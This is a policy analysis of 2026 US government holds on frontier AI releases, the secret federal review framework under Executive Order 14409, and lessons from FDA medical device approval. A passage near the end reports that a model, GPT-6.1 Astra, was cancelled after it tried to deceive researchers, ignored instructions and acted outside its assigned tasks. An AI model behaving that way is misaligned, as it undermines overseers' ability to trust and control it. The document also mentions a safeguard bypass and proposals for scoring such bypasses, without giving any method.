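OpenAI's hold was milder because customers kept the model they were already using, GPT-5.5. Altman had told staff to expect a wider release a "couple of weeks" later, which proved right. Public figures are not sufficient to produce an estimate of OpenAI's lost sales like the one above for Anthropic.

The delay did not affect all customers equally, however. In *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked how to get early access "without being a f500 [Fortune 500 company] or famous person". One complaint is weak evidence, but the arrangement favoured organisations that OpenAI already knew and the government was willing to approve. A large software company in the preview could spend 13 days building on GPT-5.6 while a startup competing with it waited. A hold on everyone would have delayed more customers, but it would not have given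 some of them a head start.

OpenAI said at the time that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them.

### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares were not yet trading in June, so there is no stock price from which to judge the market's reaction. The best substitute is a pair of forecasts from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, which estimated Anthropic's value and the date of its share sale before the directive and again on June 18.

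| Forecast | Before the directive | During the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of the share sale | December 20, 2026 | December 15, 2026 |
| Chance of a sale before May 21, 2027 | 88 percent | 78 percent |
| Median value 90 days after the sale | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Low end of the likely range for that value | $750 billion | $627 billion |

The central estimates barely moved, and FutureSearch attributed the higher median value to the success of SpaceX's share sale. The shutdown mostly made bad outcomes look more likely. After the government lifted the controls, the low estimate rose to about $720 billion, recovering roughly three-quarters of its fall. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than forecast, so the shutdown does not seem to have delayed the sale. These estimates are one forecaster's judgement, which is weaker evidence than market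 prices.

Investors had more reason to worry about another hold than about the 19-day one. Olek Skwarczek of Multiples.vc told Oninvest that a reversed decision would not have a major impact on Anthropic or the AI market, but that permanent oversight from Washington would be a serious risk. He did not distinguish between oversight with and without published rules.

Some critics exaggerated the immediate damage. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, said in late June that the government had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The restrictions affected only the most capable models, and both companies were selling those models worldwide within two weeks.

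### Trust among foreign customers

In *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, written the day after Fable 5 returned, Kahn (2026) argued that the lasting damage was to trust in American suppliers. He wrote that potential customers, especially in Europe, now saw that it might be unwise to rely on American frontier models for anything essential, and that even American companies were talking more about open models.

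Europeans had good reason to worry, because the directive was aimed at foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 while everyone else lost it. Chatham House notes that the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on June 26 were all American. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, and lost it days after Anthropic offered it.

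Adding a second American supplier would not protect a European company against a repeat, since the government restricted OpenAI's new model in the same month. The company would need a supplier outside the United States, or a model it could run on its own machines. Kahn points out that the most capable open models were Chinese. Many customers with a reason to leave had no obvious alternative, because using a Chinese model could harm a Western company's reputation and Washington might try to restrict those models too.

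Anthropic's customers had not left en masse by autumn. As of September 30, more than 11,900 of them had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, including about 250 that had brought in more than $10 million, according to Rijo. The company's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

Anthropic could still have lost sales in Europe without these totals showing it. Suppose Europeans provide a fifth of its revenue and spent 10 percent less in the third quarter than they otherwise would have. The company would have lost about $340 million, which outsiders could not detect in a quarter when revenue rose by $5.4 billion. The customer counts also cover a full year, most of it before the shutdown. A company can also sign up a fallback supplier while spending more on Claude, which would show distrust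 without reducing Anthropic's sales.

A better test would track the weekly share of AI use that went to Chinese and other open-weight models from May to September. Reports that customers switched are mostly anecdotes. Services that route requests among many companies' models can measure switching, but only among their own customers, who probably switch more readily than most. Even a clear rise could have other causes. Chinese models were cheaper and had been gaining users for more than a year, and one of them, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, attracted attention in late June for its ability to find software flaws. The most convincing evidence would be a jump that began within days of June 12 and was larger in Europe than in the United States.

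The evidence that foreign governments were turning away from American technology is mixed. Kahn mentions a Financial Times report that advisers to Andy Burnham, then the likely next British prime minister, were planning to reduce the country's dependence on big American technology companies. That plan also covered data centres and worker retraining, so the shutdown was at most one reason for it. Around the same time, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

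The claim about trust is therefore plausible, and people in the industry said they felt the effect, but customers' spending had not confirmed it by autumn. That is not strong evidence against the claim, because large companies often sign contracts for a year or more, and a government that decides to fund its own frontier model will need years to build one. If the shutdown did push European customers away, much of the effect would come in 2027 or later.

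### Control or unpredictability

One reading of the episode is that government control of releases is costly, however well officials design it. Trump's order of June 2 set up a voluntary scheme, and ten days later his administration forced Fable 5 off the market. The model had already been through the kind of testing that supporters of a law want. Anthropic says its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. Customers still lost the model for nearly three weeks. A law that let officials block releases would give them a permanent power to do something similar.

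The developers' statements offer some support for this reading. OpenAI's complaint about keeping the best tools from users applies as much to an orderly hold as to an improvised one. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that tighter regulation in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places move faster.

The other reading is that the controls did most of their harm by being unpredictable, and that a published process would do less. Anthropic took this position on the day of the directive. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order met none of those standards. When the controls ended, it asked for rules "codified in strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI took a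 weaker position, saying it was working with officials on "a repeatable process for future model releases", which need not involve a law. PYMNTS reports that Paul Lekas, of a trade group that represents some of the leading AI companies, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process".

The companies' public statements are an imperfect guide to their views. According to the same report, industry representatives were afraid to press the White House in case it responded with more export controls. Large developers may also like formal rules partly because they can afford to follow them. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns about regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep others out, but it too concludes that any intervention should at least be predictable.

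An ordinary testing law would lack several of the worst features of the Fable 5 order. The order withdrew a product that people were already using, took effect immediately, and came in a letter that did not explain the specific concern. Its reliance on export law also created problems for customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might need controls to keep foreign staff from reaching a restricted model, even indirectly through internal tools and automated agents. A testing law that treated all users alike would avoid this problem and remove much of the reason for distrust abroad.

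Comparing the two models gives the second reading some support. OpenAI had shown officials what GPT-5.6 could do before its launch, its hold was six days shorter than Fable 5's, and its customers had a rough idea of when the hold would end. But these are only two cases, and Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration. In August a federal court found that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were retaliatory, although an appeals court upheld the company's designation as a security risk in September. If officials treated Anthropic more harshly for political reasons, a published process would help only if officials were required to follow it.

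GPT-5.6 is also a poor example of a predictable process. Officials published no criteria for approving the model or its early customers, and a review framework came only in August. Both restrictions were therefore improvised, although one was better coordinated. GPT-5.6's 13-day wait is more relevant to a law that allowed holds before release, because the customers who waited had never had the model.

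A published standard might have prevented the dispute over Fable 5, or at least narrowed it. Anthropic has proposed scoring each newly found way around a model's safeguards on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could match the most serious result in Amazon's report. If so, the bypass would have scored very low on the first criterion. But Anthropic was judging its own product, so a standard would need an independent body to do the scoring.

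A mandatory pre-release test would probably not have prevented the shutdown, because the bypass was found only after extensive testing and a public launch. A testing law would also need rules for flaws found after release, including how serious a flaw must be before the government can order a withdrawal and how long the developer has to fix it first. If Anthropic had been allowed to keep selling Fable 5 while it trained the new filter, its customers would have kept their access, but anyone who knew about the bypass could have used it for another two and a half weeks.

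## Federal review since August 2026 and its effect on smaller developers

After the June holds, the Trump administration set up a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. Officials finished the rules on August 1 but have not published them. Most of what outsiders know comes from the executive order behind the rules and from people who attended briefings. The secrecy makes the costs hard to measure, and smaller developers count it among their main complaints.

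### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before the directive against Fable 5. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cybersecurity and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The order does not mention CAISI, although the Commerce Department takes part through CAISI's parent agency, NIST.

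A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who use the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no limit on the partner stage. If a developer used the full 30 days and then ran a 13-day partner stage, like the one for GPT-5.6, the public would get the model 43 days after the review began. The review itself could delay release by much less, since the developer might have spent some of that time finishing the model anyway.

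The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days when a May draft allowed 90. The law firm Skadden suggested in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that developers consider allowing up to 30 days in their release timelines. A developer that does so may wait the full period even when the reviewers finish early, because it has already booked its launch and computing capacity for a later date.

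### What companies learned in August

On August 4 the administration showed the framework to about a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". No single agency conducts the review. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were jointly leading the work, with nobody in overall charge.

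Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Evaluators then test roughly what customers will get, but companies have less development work left to do during the review, so the review is more likely to delay the launch.

The framework's limits on staff access could burden developers more than any other part of it. Axios reported that during the 30 days "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, researchers could lose access to their best model for a month, which could also delay the next generation of models.

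However, the Axios report does not specify whose employees it means. The executive order calls for protections against insider risk when the government has access to a developer's model, so the limits could apply to government officials rather than the developer's staff. In that case, they would protect the developer's secrets and burden it very little. The published information does not show which group the limits cover.

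An industry accord of September 29 added a December 31 deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. That deadline has not yet passed, so it is too early to measure what the audits cost. The cost to smaller developers will depend on whether the accord applies to them and how much of an audit's price is fixed.

### Why some call it licensing

Formally, developers can decline to take part. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the White House also described participation as voluntary in July, after CNBC reported that the government had begun to decide which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

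That disclaimer gives developers little protection. It limits how officials may read one section of the order but does not stop them from using other powers, such as the export controls they applied to Fable 5. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt forced to take part could not sue to enforce the order's promise that review is voluntary.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. It describes the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later, Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, said that companies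 cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

Lawyers and trade publications have raised similar doubts. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, called the order "voluntary in form" and pointed to the procedures it creates, including classified NSA tests and a government-managed review window. TechTarget questioned whether review would be voluntary in practice for companies that sell, or hope to sell, to federal agencies. Such companies could lose contracts if they refused review, even if the government issued no export control order.

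These arguments depend heavily on what happened in June, before the framework existed. The clearest evidence against them would be a developer that declined review, released a state-of-the-art closed model and suffered no retaliation. There seems to be no public example of that since August, or of the government punishing a refusal. Calling the framework licensing is therefore an inference from how officials treated two companies, though a reasonable one. Developers deciding whether to cooperate have the same evidence, and they have much more to lose than commentators do if they are wrong.

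Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, told Nolan that the administration appeared destined to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration had, through a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress, which usually favours more regulation than Thierer does, also considers Biden's requirements small by comparison.

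Thierer's claim that the framework is arbitrary has good support, because the framework reportedly leaves its central terms undefined and spreads responsibility across several offices. His claim that it is burdensome is harder to check, because review times and developers' spending on reviews do not seem to be public.

### Developers who have not seen the rules

Companies that missed the August meeting remained uninformed about the framework, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026), but *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some smaller companies attended. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the rules, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories, according to *A secret AI review framework is an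 incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent.

The White House declined to comment for Axios' August report. The order requires the testing process to be classified, and there is a reasonable case for this, because a published test for hacking ability could show developers how to make a dangerous model look weak. But according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order does not designate the framework itself as classified. Officials could probably publish the rules on deadlines, staff access and appeals without revealing test questions.

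Most small developers will never have a model reviewed. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, so those companies would not pay for testing or wait for a result. The main burden on small developers is uncertainty, which falls on the few trying to reach the frontier. A newcomer that did not attend the briefing must ask the government whether its model is covered, without knowing how long the answer will take, while a large developer that attended can plan around the rules.

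For example, suppose a startup spends $5 million a month and plans to launch a model just before its money runs out. If it might face a 30-day review, it needs to raise another $5 million. Investors may ask for a larger share of the company in return, and the startup gives up that share even if officials later decide that its model is not covered. The figures are invented, but any company that depends on its next launch for revenue would face the same problem. Publishing a clear threshold would remove most of this problem for startups obviously below it.

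As during the GPT-5.6 preview, startups that build products on frontier models are at a disadvantage because competitors on the partner list get new models first. Young cybersecurity companies could be affected most, since the order emphasises partners that can help protect critical infrastructure. A security startup that the government does not yet know could have to compete with an established firm that has had the best model for weeks.

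### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework reportedly does not cover open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the policy. The exemption applies to large companies as well as small ones. The government would not test Meta's Llama or Nvidia's Nemotron models, according to a Reuters report relayed by SmarterX, a marketing blog. Axios reported that, under the framework's text, nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

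Nolan describes two opposite effects the exclusion could have on open-weight developers. The first is that it could help them catch up with the leading companies, because they avoid the work of supporting government evaluators and any delay to a closed rival's next release narrows the gap. Tech Brew asked whether the exclusion was a win for open-weight developers.

Second, customers may come to prefer closed models because the government has examined them. According to Nolan, even companies that work with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. If they cannot, they will miss any boost to their reputation that a review brings.

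This second effect is probably weak so far among ordinary customers. A company can prefer reviewed models only if it knows which models were reviewed, and the government does not appear to publish a list or its findings. A review of hacking abilities also does not test for the problems that worry most buyers. Developers could still advertise that they had cooperated with the government, and a cautious buyer might treat that as approval.

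The effect could be stronger in the public sector because a separate part of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure get access to AI cybersecurity tools, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of these operators. If only closed models can be covered, the government will be helping these customers get closed models in particular. An open-weight developer could then lose sales even if no customer cared about the review itself.

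No one has reliably measured either effect yet. Government purchasing records could help measure the second. If federal agencies and infrastructure operators bought fewer American open-weight products after August, while similar customers elsewhere did not, the framework would be a plausible cause. Measuring the first effect would require knowing how much the review delayed closed models.

The exemption also means federal review gives American developers no new reason to keep their weights private. Under the current rules, they can release open-weight models as freely as Chinese developers can. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which a source said China does not care about.

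But the exemption for open-weight models may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending review to these models. A developer now training an open-weight model cannot be sure which rules will apply when it finishes. The exemption also gives companies that want to avoid review a reason to publish their weights, even though this is the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. The leading closed developers are unlikely to give up their main source of revenue to avoid review, but a challenger with little revenue to lose might.

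### Whether review slowed the autumn's releases

There seems to be no public figure for how long the government reviewed any American model released since August 2026, and it is unclear which of those models went through the framework. The best-documented delays came from a developer's own decisions.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that those rules required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plans to delay the release.

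OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most powerful cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

The 27 days between the August announcement and the launch would fit within the government's 30-day window, but they don't show how long the review took. OpenAI had its own testing to do, and the government could have received the model before or after the announcement. It is also unclear whether OpenAI or the government was responsible for the limited first stage. OpenAI had safety reasons for it, but it used its Daybreak programme, whose partner list had reportedly needed government approval since July.

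Later in September, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been expected to release in October. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had cancelled the launch altogether. The model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions outside its assigned tasks.

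The table covers some of the main OpenAI and Google releases of the autumn.

| Model | Release | Reported reason for a delay or limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, to selected organisations first | OpenAI's own safety rules |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Late September | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Expected in October, then held back | Concerns of OpenAI's researchers |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | By October 28, to selected users | Unclear |
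| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18 | None known |

Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. Federal review could still have delayed each of these models. If officials can review several models at once, Google could have kept up this pace even with every model a month late, because a fixed delay does not change the time between releases.

Google's release pace does rule out a more damaging kind of review, in which officials spend 30 days on every model and examine only one at a time. That would put at least 90 days between the first release and the fourth, and Google released its four models in about half that time. Either the reviews were shorter, officials reviewed some models simultaneously, or the framework did not cover all four. No backlog of the kind that would steadily erode the American lead had stopped Google from releasing models quickly.

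Gemini 4 Carbon reached first place on Artificial Analysis's index while only selected users had access to it, and the reason for the restriction is unclear. It might be a better sign of government influence, because it is consistent with a partner stage under the framework, but it is also consistent with an ordinary preview, a shortage of computing capacity or Google's own safety precautions.

Publishing the review times would not fully show how much review delays releases. Developers keep testing and improving a model until launch, so outsiders cannot easily tell when it was ready. A 30-day review could delay a release by a full month or not at all.

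## Approval of medical devices before sale

Medical devices are the best-studied case of mandatory testing before sale. Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over them in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured several thousand women. Since then the FDA has sometimes relaxed the rules for one type of device but not for similar ones, and Europe has often required less evidence. Economists can therefore compare similar products under strict and lenient rules, which nobody can yet do for AI models.

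### Classes, fees and waiting times

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, generally only have to register their facilities. Makers of moderate-risk Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, usually apply for 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Laboratory tests and perhaps a small clinical study are often enough to show this. Class III devices, such as pacemakers and the stents that hold arteries open, generally need premarket approval (PMA), which can require randomised trials with thousands of patients.

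A device unlike anything on the market starts in Class III. Since 1997 its maker has been able to ask for a lower class through a route called De Novo.

FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page lists the fees for October 2026 to September 2027:

| Route | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 |

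A company with annual receipts of $100 million or less qualifies for the lower fee. Under the previous year's rules, a company with receipts below $30 million could also seek a waiver for its first premarket application, according to Lachman Consultants' *FY 2026 MDUFA Fees* (2025). MedTech Dive reports that a draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 would limit small-business waivers to American firms.

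In the first half of 2026, premarket approval took an average of 599 days and 510(k) clearance took 156 days, according to figures from the investment bank BTIG reported in MedTech Dive. Premarket approval had averaged 402 days a year earlier. The 599-day average covers only 23 approvals, and a few very slow ones raised it.

The FDA nevertheless meets nearly all its deadlines. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) shows that the agency decided 67 of 68 major applications from fiscal year 2023 within its 180-day target, not counting the few that went to an expert panel. The two sets of figures are compatible because the FDA's clock stops while a company answers questions. A legal deadline for testing AI models could similarly fail to protect developers if evaluators could stop the clock by asking for more information.

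Fees are a small part of the cost of FDA review. A 2010 survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies put the average total cost of dealing with the FDA at $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for a PMA device, according to *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025). The small-business discount on a PMA saves about $478,000, or 0.6 percent of that $75 million. The companies had a reason to exaggerate, but even if the true cost were a tenth as large, the discount would cover only about 6 percent of it. A similar discount on AI testing fees would do little for a small developer if most of the expense were staff, experiments and waiting.

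### Why the first applicant waits longest

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the Harvard economist Ariel Stern compared the first high-risk device in each FDA product category with those that followed. The first devices spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. She estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a device to market, because investors' money is tied up for longer.

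The first medical device in a new FDA category tends to wait longer for approval. Stern's dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology* (Stern, 2014), found that technological novelty explained almost none of the delay across her data once she accounted for being first in a category. She tested this using devices that the FDA had put in a new category although it already understood how they worked, such as some implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA approved the first defibrillator in 1984, and from 1997 it put some later designs in new categories, including a group with two electrodes in the heart instead of one. The first device in such a category still waited longer, even though the agency had been reviewing defibrillators for years.

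Approval times did depend on whether companies knew what to put in an application. After the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, later applicants won approval about 40 percent faster, a saving of 6.1 months. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* notes that this result rests on only nine devices. The FDA may also tend to publish guidelines once it has enough experience to work faster anyway, so the guidelines may account for only part of the time saved.

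Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be the first to market a new kind of device. In a conference version of the paper, *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014), financially constrained firms were 25 to 52 percent less common among pioneers. This fits the idea that they can't afford the extra wait for approval, but the expense of inventing a new kind of implant could also explain it.

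In fiscal year 2025, 81 percent of De Novo applicants qualified as small businesses, compared with 51 percent of 510(k) applicants, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. De Novo is a route for novel devices, so small firms evidently do go first when the risk is moderate and the process is cheaper than a PMA. But there were only 69 De Novo applications that year, and the figures leave out companies that never applied.

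### What happened when the FDA asked for less

Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device to a less strictly regulated class. He compared each type with similar types that were not reclassified over the same years. If patents for a reclassified type rose by ten a year and patents for its comparison group rose by three, he would attribute the difference of seven to the new rules. He used three different comparison groups and found no sign that the reclassified types had already been growing faster before the change.

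On its own initiative, the FDA moved twelve device types from Class III to Class II, including daily-wear soft contact lenses. Patents and new device submissions rose by 140 to 337 percent, depending on the measure and the comparison group. The new patents also received more citations. Some of the jump in submissions came from products that companies had already developed or were already selling in Europe, but patents rose gradually over several years, which suggests new research.

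These percentages make the increases look larger than they were because the starting numbers were small. The number of companies making their first FDA submission rose by 600 percent, but only from about one a decade to about seven for each type of device. Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, put the gains in an earlier version of the study at about 15 patents a year for each type, on a base of eight, and 2.3 new devices, on a base of 0.5.

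The gains went mostly to companies with little experience of the FDA. New submissions rose by about 850 percent among the least experienced quarter of firms and 50 percent among the most experienced. The inexperienced firms again started from a lower base, but the pattern is what one would expect if learning the FDA's process is a fixed compliance cost that established firms have already paid.

Moving devices from Class II to Class I, which removed the review almost entirely, had weaker effects on innovation. Patents rose by 62 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant against Rogers's preferred comparison group. The price of procedures using these devices fell by 32 percent when an AI model matched devices to procedures, but by less than half as much when human coders did the matching.

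More surprisingly, reported hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 percent relative to similar devices after the move from Class II to Class I. Rogers thinks the main reason is that companies lost a legal defence they had while their devices were under review, so they had more to fear from lawsuits. Safety improved most at large companies, which have more to lose in court. It didn't change after a 2015 deregulation of devices whose makers had no such defence to lose.

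The move from Class III to Class II left that legal defence in place, but the evidence on its safety is less reassuring. Serious incidents did not change consistently, but the study's preferred comparison suggested a meaningful rise in hospitalisations. The study covered only twelve types of device, so it could easily have missed a real increase in harm.

Rogers also found that results depended on how long a type of device had existed. The predicted effect on safety turned from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years for moves out of Class III and 63 years for moves out of Class II. These ages are rough because they come from fitting a straight line through scattered results. A plausible explanation is that testing before sale is most useful while people are still discovering how a product fails.

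The current paper's conclusions are therefore more cautious than those of an early version. The Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators*, a brief based on a February 2023 draft, said that regulating Class II devices might forgo benefits of up to $55 billion a year across all 2,500 types. The 2025 version estimates a benefit of $53 million a year for each reclassified type, and recommends considering reclassification for types that are old enough. Only about a quarter of Class II types are more than 63 years old.

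### What longer trials told doctors

Rogers measured what companies invented and whether patients were harmed, but not whether doctors could tell a good device from a mediocre one. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied the benefit of being able to tell, using data on coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that keep heart arteries open. The data cover monthly prices and sales from 2004 to 2013 at 372 American hospitals and 416 in five European countries.

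Both regions checked stents for safety, but the United States also demanded strong evidence that they worked.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Products with a published trial before entry | 86 percent | 20 percent |
| Median number of patients in published trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median total trial time | 28 months | 19 months |
| Average number of products on the market | 11 | 39 |

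Stents sold in both Europe and America reached America an average of 10 months later, or 17 months later for the more advanced drug-coated stents. In a typical month, 49 percent of the stents that European doctors used were not yet available to doctors in America.

To find out whether the extra evidence was worth having, Grennan and Town looked at European stent sales while some of the stents were in American trials. Use of those stents rose and became steadier over time, as one would expect if doctors were learning how good the stents were. Stents outside the trials showed neither pattern. Doctors seemed to learn almost nothing about quality from using stents in everyday practice, partly because nobody systematically collected the results.

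They then built a model of the market to estimate how much testing would be best. In the model, each month of trials adds the same amount of information, but the remaining uncertainty falls more and more slowly. Their published estimates imply roughly

uncertainty = 1 / √(28 + 1.9*T*),

where *T* is the number of months of trials beyond the European minimum. The table shows what this means for patients. The last column is the average value a patient loses because a stent turns out worse than the doctor expected.

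| Testing | Uncertainty about quality | Patients who get a stent | Loss per stent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 12.5 percent | $1,096 |
| European minimum | 0.19 | 24.0 percent | $560 |
| 6 months more | 0.16 | 26.4 percent | $429 |
| 12 months more | 0.14 | 27.9 percent | $348 |
| 18 months more | 0.13 | 29.0 percent | $292 |
| 30 months more | 0.11 | 30.3 percent | $221 |

Without any testing, about half as many patients would get a stent, because doctors would often choose another treatment over an untested device. The first six extra months of testing save $131 per stent, and the last twelve save $71. But in the model, testing also delays patients' access and adds trial costs of $1.6 million a month, which keep some products off the market.

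The best balance was 16 or 17 months of testing beyond the European minimum, close to what the United States required. Moving to it would have raised the total benefit to European patients and manufacturers by about 4 to 6 percent. An abstract of a 2015 version of *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* had put the possible gain at 20 percent. The 4 to 6 percent gain falls to between 1 and 3 percent once the model includes Europeans' free access to the results of American trials.

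### Why the studies point in different directions

Rogers's results seem to favour less testing, and Grennan and Town's seem to favour more. Much of the difference comes from the products they studied. Rogers looked at established devices that the FDA had judged safe enough for lighter rules, while Grennan and Town looked at stents, which are life-sustaining implants that companies were constantly redesigning. A regulator could accept both findings by testing new stents thoroughly and keeping lighter rules for established products such as ventilator tubing.

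Grennan and Town took the supply of inventions as given, so their model doesn't count a stent that nobody developed because approval was too expensive. If strict rules discourage the invention of stents as much as Rogers found for other devices, the best trial length is shorter than Grennan and Town estimated. Rogers would miss the loss from doctors knowing less about which device worked best, unless it showed up as serious incidents.

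Stern's finding is easier to reconcile with both, because publishing clear requirements shortens the wait without reducing the evidence. But clear requirements can't remove all the delay. Most of the extra time in American stent trials went into recruiting patients, and no guideline would have sped that up much.

European evidence on how delay affects innovation has been weaker. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, reports that until that year, companies' own accounts were the main support for the claim that slow approval under Europe's newer, stricter device rules reduces innovation. One new study it describes uses an economic model in which each month of assessment removes a month of protected sales, because a patent's term runs from filing. The model estimates that up to three more years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe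 by about 13 percent, but the size of the effect depends on the model's assumptions.

### How far the results apply to AI models

Waiting times as long as those for medical devices would seriously harm frontier AI development. If a developer finishes a model every 60 days, as in the earlier example, it would have two newer models ready before a 156-day review of the first one ended. Stern's 7.2-month delay is about as long as Epoch AI's estimate of the American lead over China. A 30-day hold is much shorter, even relative to the life of the product, but it would still last half the time between models.

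Delay also harms device makers and AI developers differently. A device maker loses part of a fixed period of patent protection. An AI developer that faces the same hold on every model still sells each one for 60 days before its successor arrives, but it loses ground to rivals that the rule doesn't cover. American device makers could limit their losses by selling in Europe first. A hold on an AI model could allow that too, but a government worried about cyberattacks would have little reason to let foreigners have the model while Americans waited.

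AI tests can be much faster than device trials because evaluators can run a model thousands of times in a day instead of recruiting patients and following them for a year. When Grennan and Town assumed in their model that doctors learned five times as much from each month of trials, the best trial length fell to between 9 and 11 months, and the benefit more than doubled. When they assumed that doctors learned a fifth as much, the best policy was almost no extra testing. These durations don't apply to AI, but the pattern suggests that short tests can be well worth a delay if they are informative, while uninformative tests don't justify even a brief one. How well current tests predict real misuse therefore matters more than whether a hold lasts 20 days or 30.

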